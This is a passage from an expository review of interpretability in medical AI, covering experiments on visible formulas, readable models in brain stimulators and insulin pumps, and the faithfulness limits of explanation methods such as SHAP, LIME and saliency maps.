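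In the first experiment, some people saw a model with two inputs and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some could see the formula and the rest saw only its output. The two-input formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Four groups saw the same apartments and the same model predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model predicted its output for each of twelve new ones, then saw the output and estimated the price themselves.

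People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so it passed the test of simulatability. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula valued it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. For the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's. Later experiments investigated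 why.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the three-bathroom overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First version, New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing any model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

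Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already written down, because people who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped that step, so anchoring on their own prediction of the model cannot fully explain it. The results for the visible eight-input formula also fit overload. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

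The experiments used lay participants and only linear models, and nobody's health was at stake. A pharmacist might spot an odd prescription more readily than a lay person spots an odd apartment. But a similar failure could occur in dosing if a clinician checks the arithmetic of the correction rule and forgets that the patient has just been for a long run, which the rule ignores. The experiments suggest two simple remedies, warning clinicians separately about unusual cases and asking them for their own dose before they see the model's.

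Visible formulas did help the researchers. They chose the unusual apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had plenty of time and were looking for a failure, as a developer or regulator would be.

Later work suggests that more information doesn't always overwhelm people. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with no training in AI received explanations of AI agents' actions. Participants were most accurate when they had both a saliency map and a chart breaking down the rewards the agent was pursuing, and less accurate with either alone.

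People can also respond to evidence they do not understand. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) reports a study in which 32 participants saw the results of a check on whether a model's findings matched those of a clinical trial. Participants' confidence in the treatment rose when the check succeeded and fell when it failed, though the effect was significant in only one of three scenarios. Yet 20 of the 32 were unsure what the check involved or described it wrongly, and people who cannot describe a check are unlikely to notice when someone has done it badly.

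### Clinically meaningful explainability

Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, argue that existing methods show how algorithms are structured, but clinicians need help with clinical reasoning. They define clinically meaningful explainability as a system's capacity to give its users, particularly clinicians and patients, explanations that are "interpretable, actionable, and relevant within clinical reasoning". Such explanations should let users trust the system for good reasons, make informed decisions and remain accountable.

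Explanations under this definition are meant to help someone decide on treatment, which distinguishes them from ordinary explainability. If software recommends the first settings for a Parkinson's patient's brain stimulator, the explanation should identify the patient data it used, show how comparable settings have affected symptoms and side effects, and state the safety considerations. Explanations should also have cognitive fit, meaning they suit the clinician's knowledge and working routine. A neurologist may learn more from a graph of a brain signal alongside symptoms than from a map of network weights. Ethical adequacy requires explanations to support patients' autonomy, keep people accountable and avoid harm.

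Much of the Parkinson's explanation would give evidence that the settings are good without explaining how the software chose them. Schopp and colleagues also ask for faithfulness, and want trials to measure it alongside usefulness. But their paper is a viewpoint that proposes a reference architecture, NeuroXplain, and reports no experiment.

They seem mistaken in holding that a technically precise explanation fails ethically if it undermines the clinician's confidence, because a good explanation should do that when the recommendation is bad. They also suggest decision confidence as a possible measure of success, but Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations generally raise confidence, and a rise doesn't show that the confidence was deserved.

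Their case for tailoring explanations to the reader is stronger. The table draws on their account and on Phillips and colleagues. Its last column applies Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice that a test should match the claim.

| Reader | Purpose | Suitable explanation | A fitting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults in the model and its training data | Full parameters and inputs, with cases where clinicians disagreed | Can the developer find a fault that a colleague planted? |
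| Regulator | Check that the device meets its requirements | Traceable records of training data and performance | Can the regulator predict where the model will fail? |
| Clinician | Accept, change or reject a recommendation | A few familiar quantities, with their uncertainty | Does the clinician reject bad recommendations and keep good ones in the time available? |
| Patient | Give consent and know when to switch the device off | A short reason and the device's status in plain language | Can the patient describe what the device will do and when to stop it? |

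An explanation that suits one reader may not suit another. The records a regulator needs would overwhelm a clinician adjusting a stimulator, and the short reason a patient needs would be useless for debugging. These differences are manageable if the system can produce several explanations from the same facts, an ability that Phillips and colleagues consider a strength.

Conflict between plausibility and faithfulness is harder to manage, especially since Schopp and colleagues report that clinicians tend to put clinical plausibility ahead of explainability. Suppose the dosing network relies heavily on the brand of pump, because one brand was common among the patients in its training data who needed more insulin. A faithful explanation would rank the brand near the top, which would look absurd to an endocrinologist, while an unfaithful one that cited rising glucose would look sensible. Developers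 who chose between explanation methods by asking endocrinologists which looked better would choose the unfaithful one and lose the evidence that the network needs retraining. They could avoid this by testing the methods for faithfulness before asking endocrinologists what they think of the results.

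## Can a model that doses or stimulates be made readable without losing accuracy?

A developer who builds a readable model does not have to choose between explanation methods. If the brand of pump affects the dose, the brand appears in the rule with a number beside it, where an endocrinologist can see it and object. Many engineers expect a readable model to be less accurate. Whether it is depends on the kind of data and on which readable form they try.

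### Five readable forms

A threshold rule takes one action when a signal is above a set value and another when it is below. An overseer can check such a rule completely because it has one input and a few settings. For a brain stimulator, the overseer would check which signal strength raises the current and how often the patient's brain reaches it. But the rule responds only to that signal.

A linear model can weigh several inputs at once. Suppose a stimulator records beta power and also gamma power, a faster rhythm that tends to be high during the involuntary movements known as dyskinesia. Its rule might be

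score = 2 × beta − gamma − 3,

with the current rising when the score is positive and falling when it is negative. If beta is 2.5 and gamma is 1, the score is 1 and the current rises. If gamma then climbs to 3, the score is −1 and the current falls. A reader can see that two units of gamma cancel one unit of beta, and that they do so at every level. That is also the form's weakness, because a linear model cannot represent a signal that is dangerous at both extremes. Readers can also misjudge the weights, whose size depends on the units. If engineers recorded gamma in units a thousand times smaller, its weight would shrink to a thousandth and every decision would stay the same.

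A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights and yes-or-no inputs. For instance, a night-time alarm for low glucose might give 2 points if glucose is below 100, and 1 point each if glucose is falling, if the patient exercised that day and if more than two units of insulin are still active. The alarm sounds at 3 points. A nurse can add this up without a calculator, and a regulator can list all 16 combinations of answers and see that eight set off the alarm. The drawback is that a glucose of 99 adds 2 points while a nearly identical reading of 101 adds none.

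A decision tree can treat the same input differently in different circumstances. It might ignore a fall in glucose when the level is above 150 mg/dL but suspend insulin for the same fall when the level is below 100. An overseer can look up how many patients in the training data reached each leaf of the tree, and should distrust a dose based on only four patients. But a tree's output can jump at its splits, and a slightly different set of training patients can produce a very different tree.

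A generalised additive model replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

*g*(expected output) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Here *β*₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve the computer fits to the data for one input. The function *g* is fixed in advance and keeps a predicted probability between 0 and 1. A model that predicts a dose does not need *g*. To find an insulin dose, a reader would look up the height of the glucose curve at the patient's glucose level, do the same for active insulin and any other inputs, and add the heights to *β*₀.

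An endocrinologist can check the shape of each curve. If the glucose curve dips between 300 and 320, the model gives less insulin to people who need more, probably because few patients in the data had such readings. The developer can flatten the dip. Simply adding up the curves cannot capture inputs that change each other's effect, such as exercise, which matters more when a lot of insulin is active. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs and draw it as a coloured grid. But 20 inputs make 190 possible pairs, and a model that used most of them would no longer be readable.

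### What the devices run

The adaptive brain stimulator that US regulators approved for Parkinson's disease in February 2025 runs a threshold rule. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) lists the settings a clinician picks: a signal between 8 and 30 cycles per second, one or two thresholds, and the highest and lowest permitted current. The clinician can also adjust how long the signal must stay past a threshold before the device responds, and how long the current then takes to change, from 250 milliseconds to 30 minutes. Patients can pause the adaptive mode, which returns the device to a fixed current that the clinician has chosen.

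These settings change the treatment a good deal, and someone who knew only that stimulation rises with beta activity would not know about them. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians programmed the device in its pivotal trial. With one threshold, the current moved between its limits in a quarter of a second, which the designers hoped would shorten long bursts of beta activity. With two thresholds, it took 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall, slow enough to follow a drug wearing off. Some earlier trials had let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms returned, so clinicians in this trial set the lower limit at a current that still helped.

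Nothing in the rule comes from machine learning. The device's maker, Medtronic, describes the range outside which stimulation changes as "clinician-defined". But choosing the signal takes judgement. With patients on their medication, clinicians in the trial found a usable peak in 56 of 66 people, while Stanslaski and colleagues report that an automatic peak-finder, run later on recordings, found such a peak in 45 of 63. The finished rule is easy to read, but it doesn't record why the clinician chose that peak.

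NeuroPace's epilepsy implant also uses thresholds. According to Marks and colleagues, it can apply up to three detection tools to a brain recording. One measures line length, the distance the trace travels up and down within a short window, which grows as activity becomes faster or larger. Clinicians can join the tools with AND or OR, which makes a rule much like a very small decision tree. The device delivers at most five bouts of stimulation for each detected event.

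Spinal cord stimulators that adjust themselves follow an even simpler rule. They measure the nerve response to each pulse and change the charge of the next pulse to keep the response at a target. Marks and colleagues warn that the same measured response can come from a different number of active nerve fibres when the patient moves, because the spinal cord also shifts relative to the recording electrode. Someone who understands the rule can therefore still be wrong about its effect on the body.

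Engineers have built insulin controllers mainly on two textbook control laws, both more elaborate than the correction-dose rule. One adds up three terms:

insulin rate = *a* × (glucose above target) + *b* × (that excess added up over time) + *c* × (how fast glucose is changing).

This is a linear model, and a reader can see what each term contributes. The other control law, model predictive control, uses equations for how the body responds to insulin. Engineers usually write these from physiology and fit a few numbers to the individual. At each reading, the software forecasts glucose over the next few hours for many possible sequences of doses, picks the best sequence and delivers only its first dose. A specialist can read every equation, but nobody could work out the dose by hand in a reasonable time because it comes from a search. The controller therefore fails Lipton's strictest criterion,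 even though it contains no neural network.

Even a simple control rule can be unreadable if it is kept secret. Marks and colleagues note that pump makers license some algorithms from other companies, and that all the systems sold in the United States have the algorithm built into the pump's own software. Some people with diabetes have written open-source controllers, whose code anyone can read, and Marks and colleagues report that these still achieve better outcomes than commercial systems. People who build their own pump software probably manage their diabetes unusually closely, so openness may not be the cause. But the result suggests that a controller can perform well when its rule is public.

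### A research implant that can use a learned rule

Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research implant, can run a rule trained on data. *Analysis-rcs-data*, a paper on software for working with the implant's recordings, explains that the device computes the power in chosen frequency bands and then applies linear discriminant analysis. This method finds the weights that best separate two labelled states, such as moving well and moving slowly. Schopp and colleagues instead call the detector an eight-dimensional linear support vector machine, which finds the weights differently. In both descriptions the implant compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so an overseer would read either kind of rule in the same way.

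To predict what the implant will do, a reader needs to know its settings for computing band power as well as its weights. These settings, such as the length of each stretch of signal, change the numbers that go into the sum, so two implants with identical weights could stimulate differently. The software lets researchers test such settings on a computer before trying them on a patient.

Researchers don't always use all the complexity the implant allows. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* reports a trial in which the algorithm used one frequency band and one threshold to switch between two levels of stimulation. The lower level was half the patient's usual amplitude, and the researchers aimed to time the changes to the swing of the opposite leg. They measured the signal's accuracy for each patient and then tuned the threshold. *Sleep-Aware Adaptive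 Deep Brain Stimulation Control* describes a more complex design for four people with Parkinson's disease, with one linear detector for movement and another for sleep on each side of the brain. On one patient's right side, stimulation was 2.6 milliamps when gamma was high and 3.2 when it was low. In both studies, people chose the kind of rule and signal, and used data to help set a few numbers.

### What researchers are training

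Published research uses a wider mix of models. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 239 studies published up to April 2025. Of these, 147 used only classical machine learning, 58 only deep learning and 31 both. None of the systems had reached routine clinical use.

Souei and colleagues are too generous in counting interpretability among the strengths of the classical models, which include random forests and support vector machines. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree may be readable, but nobody can follow how their outputs are combined. Support vector machines are readable when the boundary they draw is a straight line, but generally not otherwise. The table sorts the models in the 73 studies of adaptive stimulation, some of which used several kinds.

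| Kind of model | Studies | Could a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and closely related | 24 | Yes, if it has few inputs |
| Support vector machines and similar | 23 | Only the linear versions |
| Trees and combinations of trees | 17 | A small tree, but not a forest |
| Feedforward and representation-learning networks | 18 | No |

We cannot tell from these counts which kind is more accurate, because the studies differed too much for Souei and colleagues to pool their results. But their figures give reason to doubt a reported advantage for a complex model. Only two of the 73 studies tested a model on patients from another institution. In 63 of the full 239, the model had more input features than training examples, which can let a flexible model fit the noise in its data almost perfectly. Accuracy also falls over time. One set of models that recognised sleep from brain signals fell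 from 92 to 76 percent accuracy across nights. A loss that large would far outweigh a neural network's advantage of two or three points over a linear model.

### The asthma patients who seemed safe

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, made of readable rules and trained on the same data, contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

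Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same link between asthma and lower risk, and might have learned other patterns that nobody had found.

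In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to pneumonia data with a generalised additive model that included some terms for pairs of inputs. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but this time experts could see the term and remove it. The model was about as accurate as random forests and other methods that are much harder to read.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so asthma predicted survival among them too, and a model that treated asthma as protective could score higher than one that did not. Similarly, if doctors give the highest doses of a drug to the sickest patients, a model trained on their records may associate the drug with death.

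The case does not prove that people who read a model will find most of its faults. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They have no such expectations about how a particular brain rhythm should affect stimulation. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that medical knowledge is often too incomplete to tell a causal relationship from a spurious one. Removing the asthma term may not remove the whole problem, since other inputs correlated with asthma can carry part of the pattern.

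The case also doesn't show that a hospital must use a readable model on patients. The original warning came from reading one model and drawing a conclusion about another. A developer could train a readable model to find misleading patterns in the data, correct the data, and then train a neural network on it. The network could still learn misleading patterns that the readable model missed.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

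*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out Rudin's argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her case is strongest for structured data, such as a table with columns for age, heart rate or glucose. When such data are carefully prepared, simple models can perform about as well as deep networks. Her examples include the pneumonia study, a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from insurance claims, and scoring systems. This is plausible, because people already did much of the work of finding useful inputs when they chose what to measure.

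Rudin adds that readability can raise accuracy. Developers who understand a model's results can see what is wrong with the data and build a better model, and this improvement may be larger than the original difference between methods. She concludes that people should use a black box for high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model can match it. That puts the burden of proof on the black box's developer, which seems right for a device that doses people. But a developer can never show that no such model exists, so a regulator could only ask for evidence of a serious attempt to build one.

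Her claim is weaker for images and raw neural signals. A single pixel or electrode voltage reading means nothing by itself, so an additive model with a curve for each pixel or reading would be unreadable and inaccurate. Grote notes that the breakthrough studies in which models matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning. In the review by Souei and colleagues, 24 of the 62 studies on locating the target for an electrode used convolutional networks, a type of deep network suited to images.

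Engineers can make a model that works from raw signals easier to read by first computing something meaningful from them. Adaptive stimulators, for example, reduce thousands of voltage readings to beta power. A readable rule can then control the stimulation, but without the information that beta power leaves out. Souei and colleagues describe deep networks that find patterns in electrode recordings which people struggle to detect by eye or ear. If such patterns predict symptoms better than beta power does, there is a trade-off between readability and accuracy for that task.

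Feedback can make a small loss of accuracy matter less. An insulin controller that gives slightly too little will measure a higher glucose at the next reading and give more. Feedback does not help with an insulin overdose or a missed seizure. Comparisons of prediction accuracy on recorded data may therefore exaggerate some differences between controllers and hide others. Comparing time in the target range, or hours with symptoms under control, would be more informative.

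### Grote's middle way

Grote defends interpretable models conditionally. He distinguishes a strong version of the idea, which uses only simple models such as regression and decision trees, from a moderate one, which builds readable parts into a deep network. He thinks simple models are unlikely to be an equal substitute for deep learning on clinical tasks where it performs exceptionally well, and he finds the moderate version more promising.

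One of his examples is BagNets, networks that score small patches of an image separately and then combine the scores linearly, so a reader can see how much each patch counted. They came close to the best deep networks on a standard test of image recognition. Another is a model for breast scans by Barnett and colleagues (2021), which compares suspicious areas with typical examples it learned with help from radiologists' markings. Its probability of ranking a random cancer above a random harmless lesion was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91.

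The model's score of 0.84 means it ranks 16 pairs in a hundred wrongly, while the radiologists ranked 9 wrongly. Grote says this comes close to the radiologists, but the difference is not small for a decision about a biopsy. He also points out that it is unclear how the model compares with an unconstrained deep network, so we cannot tell from this example how much accuracy is lost by making parts of the model readable.

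Simple models can mislead people too. Like Lipton, Grote warns that a large decision tree can be hard to grasp. He also cites the apartment-price experiments, where seeing the formula sometimes made people worse at correcting its mistakes. A hospital might therefore check a readable model less carefully than it would a black box, assuming that somebody would notice a fault.

Grote replies to the accuracy objection that many record-breaking models owe part of their lead to quirks of the test data, so a constrained model may look worse on the test but hold up better in another hospital. He admits that this is an empirical argument, which would fail if a new black box did better in well-designed comparisons. Even then, he would lean towards a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily over one that is usually superb but occasionally goes badly wrong. That preference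 makes sense for a pump, where one large overdose can outweigh months of slightly better control. But a readable model is not necessarily steady, and a linear model can fail as badly as a neural network when its input drifts.

### When a less accurate model might be better for patients

The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because patients may suffer if doctors reject more accurate ones. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be lethal too, because a recommendation helps a patient only if somebody acts on it sensibly. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

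A readable model that is less accurate than a black box can still lead to more patients getting the right dose, if physicians follow it often enough. Suppose the black box recommends the right dose in 90 percent of cases, the readable model does so in 86 percent, and a physician working alone chooses it in 75 percent. If physicians follow the black box half the time, regardless of whether it is right, patients get the right dose in 82.5 percent of cases. The readable model does better only if physicians follow it more than about 68 percent of the time. If it were right in just 80 percent of cases, it would do worse than the black box even if physicians always followed it.

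For a less accurate but readable model to do better than a black box, the loss of accuracy has to be small, and opacity has to be a large part of what puts physicians off. If they distrust the black box because they once saw it fail, a readable model that fails more often may do no better. Physicians might also use a readable model more selectively, rejecting its advice mainly when it is wrong, and it could then do better without being followed more often. Hatherley and colleagues rely on studies of how people respond to algorithms, not on trials that compare patients' health under the two kinds of model. The evidence supports their claim, which is only that the less accurate model may sometimes be better.

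They add that designers have a reason to favour readable models even if clinicians' preference for them is irrational, because a model that clinicians refuse to use benefits nobody. Some clinicians also want less accuracy from a model than its designers assume. In one study they cite, a pathologist who used software to mark suspicious areas of an image said it didn't have to be very accurate, since the pathologist would examine those areas anyway.

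Most of this argument applies to decision support. An insulin pump delivers its dose whether or not a physician finds the rule convincing, so in the example the black box would keep its full four-point lead. Readability could still help if it led more patients to use the pump or clinicians to choose better settings. A clinician who knows the correction-dose rule can see why a patient's glucose keeps falling too low after corrections, and raise the correction factor.

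## How are black-box models explained, and do the explanations match the model?

For some tasks no readable model works well enough, so the developer uses a black box and explains its outputs afterwards. Most explanation methods change the model's inputs, record how the output responds, and summarize the results in a form a person can understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the explanation is therefore an output of the explanation method, not of the model, and may not reflect the model's own reasoning. Each common method measures something specific, and readers usually go wrong when they take the result as the answer to a different question.

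### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the feature attribution method SHAP on this idea. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's output and an average output. The share of input *i* is

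*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the last bracket is the change in that average when *i* is also known. The fraction weights the sets so that every order of revealing the inputs counts equally.

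Suppose a dose model has two inputs, glucose and active insulin, and gives these outputs for one patient.

| What is known | Average recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 1.0 unit |
| Glucose only | 2.0 units |
| Active insulin only | 0.6 units |
| Both | 1.2 units |

With two inputs, the formula averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be learned, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) sets out. Glucose raises the dose from 1.0 to 2.0 units if it is learned first and from 0.6 to 1.2 if it is learned second, so its share is the average of 1.0 and 0.6, or +0.8. Active insulin lowers the dose by 0.4 if it is learned first and by 0.8 if it is learned second, so its share is −0.6. The shares add up to 0.2, the difference between this patient's 1.2 units and the average of 1.0.

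These shares do not show how the two inputs interact, which a clinician would want to know. If each input had a fixed effect, the dose with both known would be 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 units, but the model recommends 1.2. The difference of −0.4 is the interaction. Active insulin takes more off the dose when the model also has this patient's glucose. SHAP splits the interaction equally, adding −0.2 to each share. A second model that averaged 1.8 units with glucose only and 0.4 with active insulin only would have the same shares, +0.8 and −0.6, but no interaction. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes an extension for tree models that estimates interactions separately but gives the reader many more numbers.

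The shares also depend on which reference patients the software uses for its average. For example, under the simple correction rule, (glucose − 120)/50, a patient at 220 has a glucose share of +1.0 if the reference patients average 170. The share is −0.6 if they come from a ward where the average is 250. The rule and the dose are the same in both cases. The minus sign means that this patient's glucose is below the ward's average, but a reader could easily take it to mean that high glucose reduces the dose.

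The software must also fill in the inputs that it treats as unknown. It can draw values from all the reference patients, but this produces odd combinations, such as a very low glucose with the trend of someone who has just eaten. Drawing only from patients whose known inputs resemble this patient's avoids them, but can assign importance to an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one the model does use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies significantly with this choice, and that some versions can contradict established medical or other expert knowledge.

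Even when everyone agrees on the reference group, SHAP can assign a score of zero to the input that determines the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents small models in which this happens. One of them becomes a dosing rule for a pump if we add one unit to every output to avoid negative doses. In fixed-dose mode, the pump gives 2 units. In its other mode, it gives 2.5 units if glucose is rising and 0.5 if it is not. All four combinations are equally common, so the average dose is 1.75 units. Suppose a patient is in fixed-dose mode and their glucose is rising. Learning the mode first raises the expected dose from 1.75 to 2, and learning it second lowers the expected dose from 2.25 to 2. SHAP averages these two changes, so the mode scores 0 even though it alone guarantees the dose. The rise in glucose scores +0.25 despite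 having no effect in this mode.

Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on a logical test of which inputs are enough to guarantee the output. SHAP's score of 0 is the right average of +0.25 and −0.25, but few clinicians who see a zero beside an input will suspect two effects that cancel.

### Surrogates, gradients and counterfactuals

LIME, another popular method, imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of one patient. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the quantity that it minimises:

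Σ [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² *π*(*x*′) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the black box, *g* is the linear model, and *x*′ is an altered copy of the patient's data. The weight *π* is larger for copies closer to the original, and the penalty Ω keeps the number of inputs in *g* small. The user reads the weights of *g* as the explanation.

Someone has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, and that choice can change the explanation. Suppose the correction rule gives at most 4 units, a limit it reaches at a glucose of 345 mg/dL when half a unit of insulin is active. For a patient at 340, copies between 336 and 344 would show the dose rising by 0.02 units for each mg/dL. Copies between 240 and 440 would give roughly half that slope, because the dose is flat over the upper half of the range. Neither slope would show that the dose has a limit.

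A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Software can compute it exactly for most neural networks, and it describes the effect of very small changes well. But the capped rule has a slope of zero at a glucose of 360, so a gradient would make glucose look irrelevant even though high glucose is the whole reason the dose is at its limit. Integrated gradients, a variant, adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline case to the real one.

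For images, researchers display gradients as saliency maps. Grad-CAM does this with gradients from one of the network's last layers. One of the neurotechnology studies that Schopp and colleagues reviewed used it to find the most relevant of 64 input channels. Such a result can point to a channel but does not show which features of its signal mattered.

Counterfactual explanations leave out even more. Suppose a pump is delivering insulin at a glucose of 110, and the explanation is that it would have stopped at 95. That could be true even if the pump runs on a complex network that would start delivering again at 92, but a reader will naturally assume that it would also have stopped at 90. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, add that software usually finds counterfactuals by a heuristic search, so it may miss a closer one.

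### Testing explanations against the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that any explanation ought to pass. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change too. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map.

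The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from properly trained networks. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any training or model, did the same. A person judging the maps by eye could have approved all of them.

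*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of these checks depend on the task, which makes a failure weaker evidence against a method. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed when pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence that a method's maps are accurate, because a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it, and nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

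A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Researchers can also keep only those inputs and check whether the output stays the same, as *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, do fairly well on deletion. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), removing the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probabilities of six models by 18.3 percentage points on average. The change was 16.3 points for LIME and 4.7 points for five random inputs. The rankings therefore contain real information about the models.

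Explanations seem to match the model less well when the inputs are correlated. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test 6 percent of the time on Californian house prices. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26 percent of the time and LIME 20 percent. The wine result is probably the better guide to physiological data, since glucose, its trend, active insulin and the time since the last meal are all related.

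An explanation can also identify which inputs matter without showing whether they raise or lower the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, the kind of internal part that mechanistic interpretability studies. The researchers then altered the features and measured the effects. SHAP's estimates of importance had a modest correlation with those effects, 0.26 to 0.28, and its estimates of direction had no significant correlation with them. In the linear version of the experiment, the linear model's weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. Language-model features are very different from insulin doses, but direction matters in dosing because it determines whether a patient gets more insulin or less.

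### Disagreement and deception

Different methods often explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, but 19 also counted it as a disagreement when methods gave an input opposite signs. One had seen an earlier bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

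Some disagreement between explanations is harmless because the methods measure different things. For the patient at 360 under the capped rule, a gradient assigns glucose zero and SHAP normally assigns it a large positive share, and both are correct by their own definitions. Disagreement becomes dangerous when people choose between explanations badly. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, and in 86 percent of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A supplier with conflicting explanations could show a hospital whichever one looks best.

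Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. Explanations of models with identical predictions credited different inputs in more than a third of cases, mainly because the models belonged to different families of function. These explanations are not necessarily wrong, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs, as in Rudin's example of age, criminal history and race. But doctors should not read an attribution as a discovery about a disease, since the attribution for an equally accurate model might be different. A manufacturer that replaces one model with another could also change many of the explanations even if every dose stayed the same.

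Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can build a model whose decisions depend purely on race or gender while LIME and SHAP attribute them to harmless inputs. Regulators who suspect concealment therefore need access to the model itself and tests on realistic cases, because SHAP plots alone cannot rule it out.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Even an honest developer's attributions may not help a clinician predict the model's behavior. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline average. If a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

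The core of the argument can be shown with two dosing networks whose only input is glucose. Both recommend 1.5 units at a glucose of 220, and both average 1.0 unit over the reference patients. Completeness requires the inputs' shares to add up to the difference between the recommendation and the average, so glucose gets a share of +0.5 in both networks. Yet as glucose rises from 220 to 230, one network may give more insulin and the other less. The share depends on how the networks dose patients far from 220, but the clinician wants to know how the dose changes near 220.

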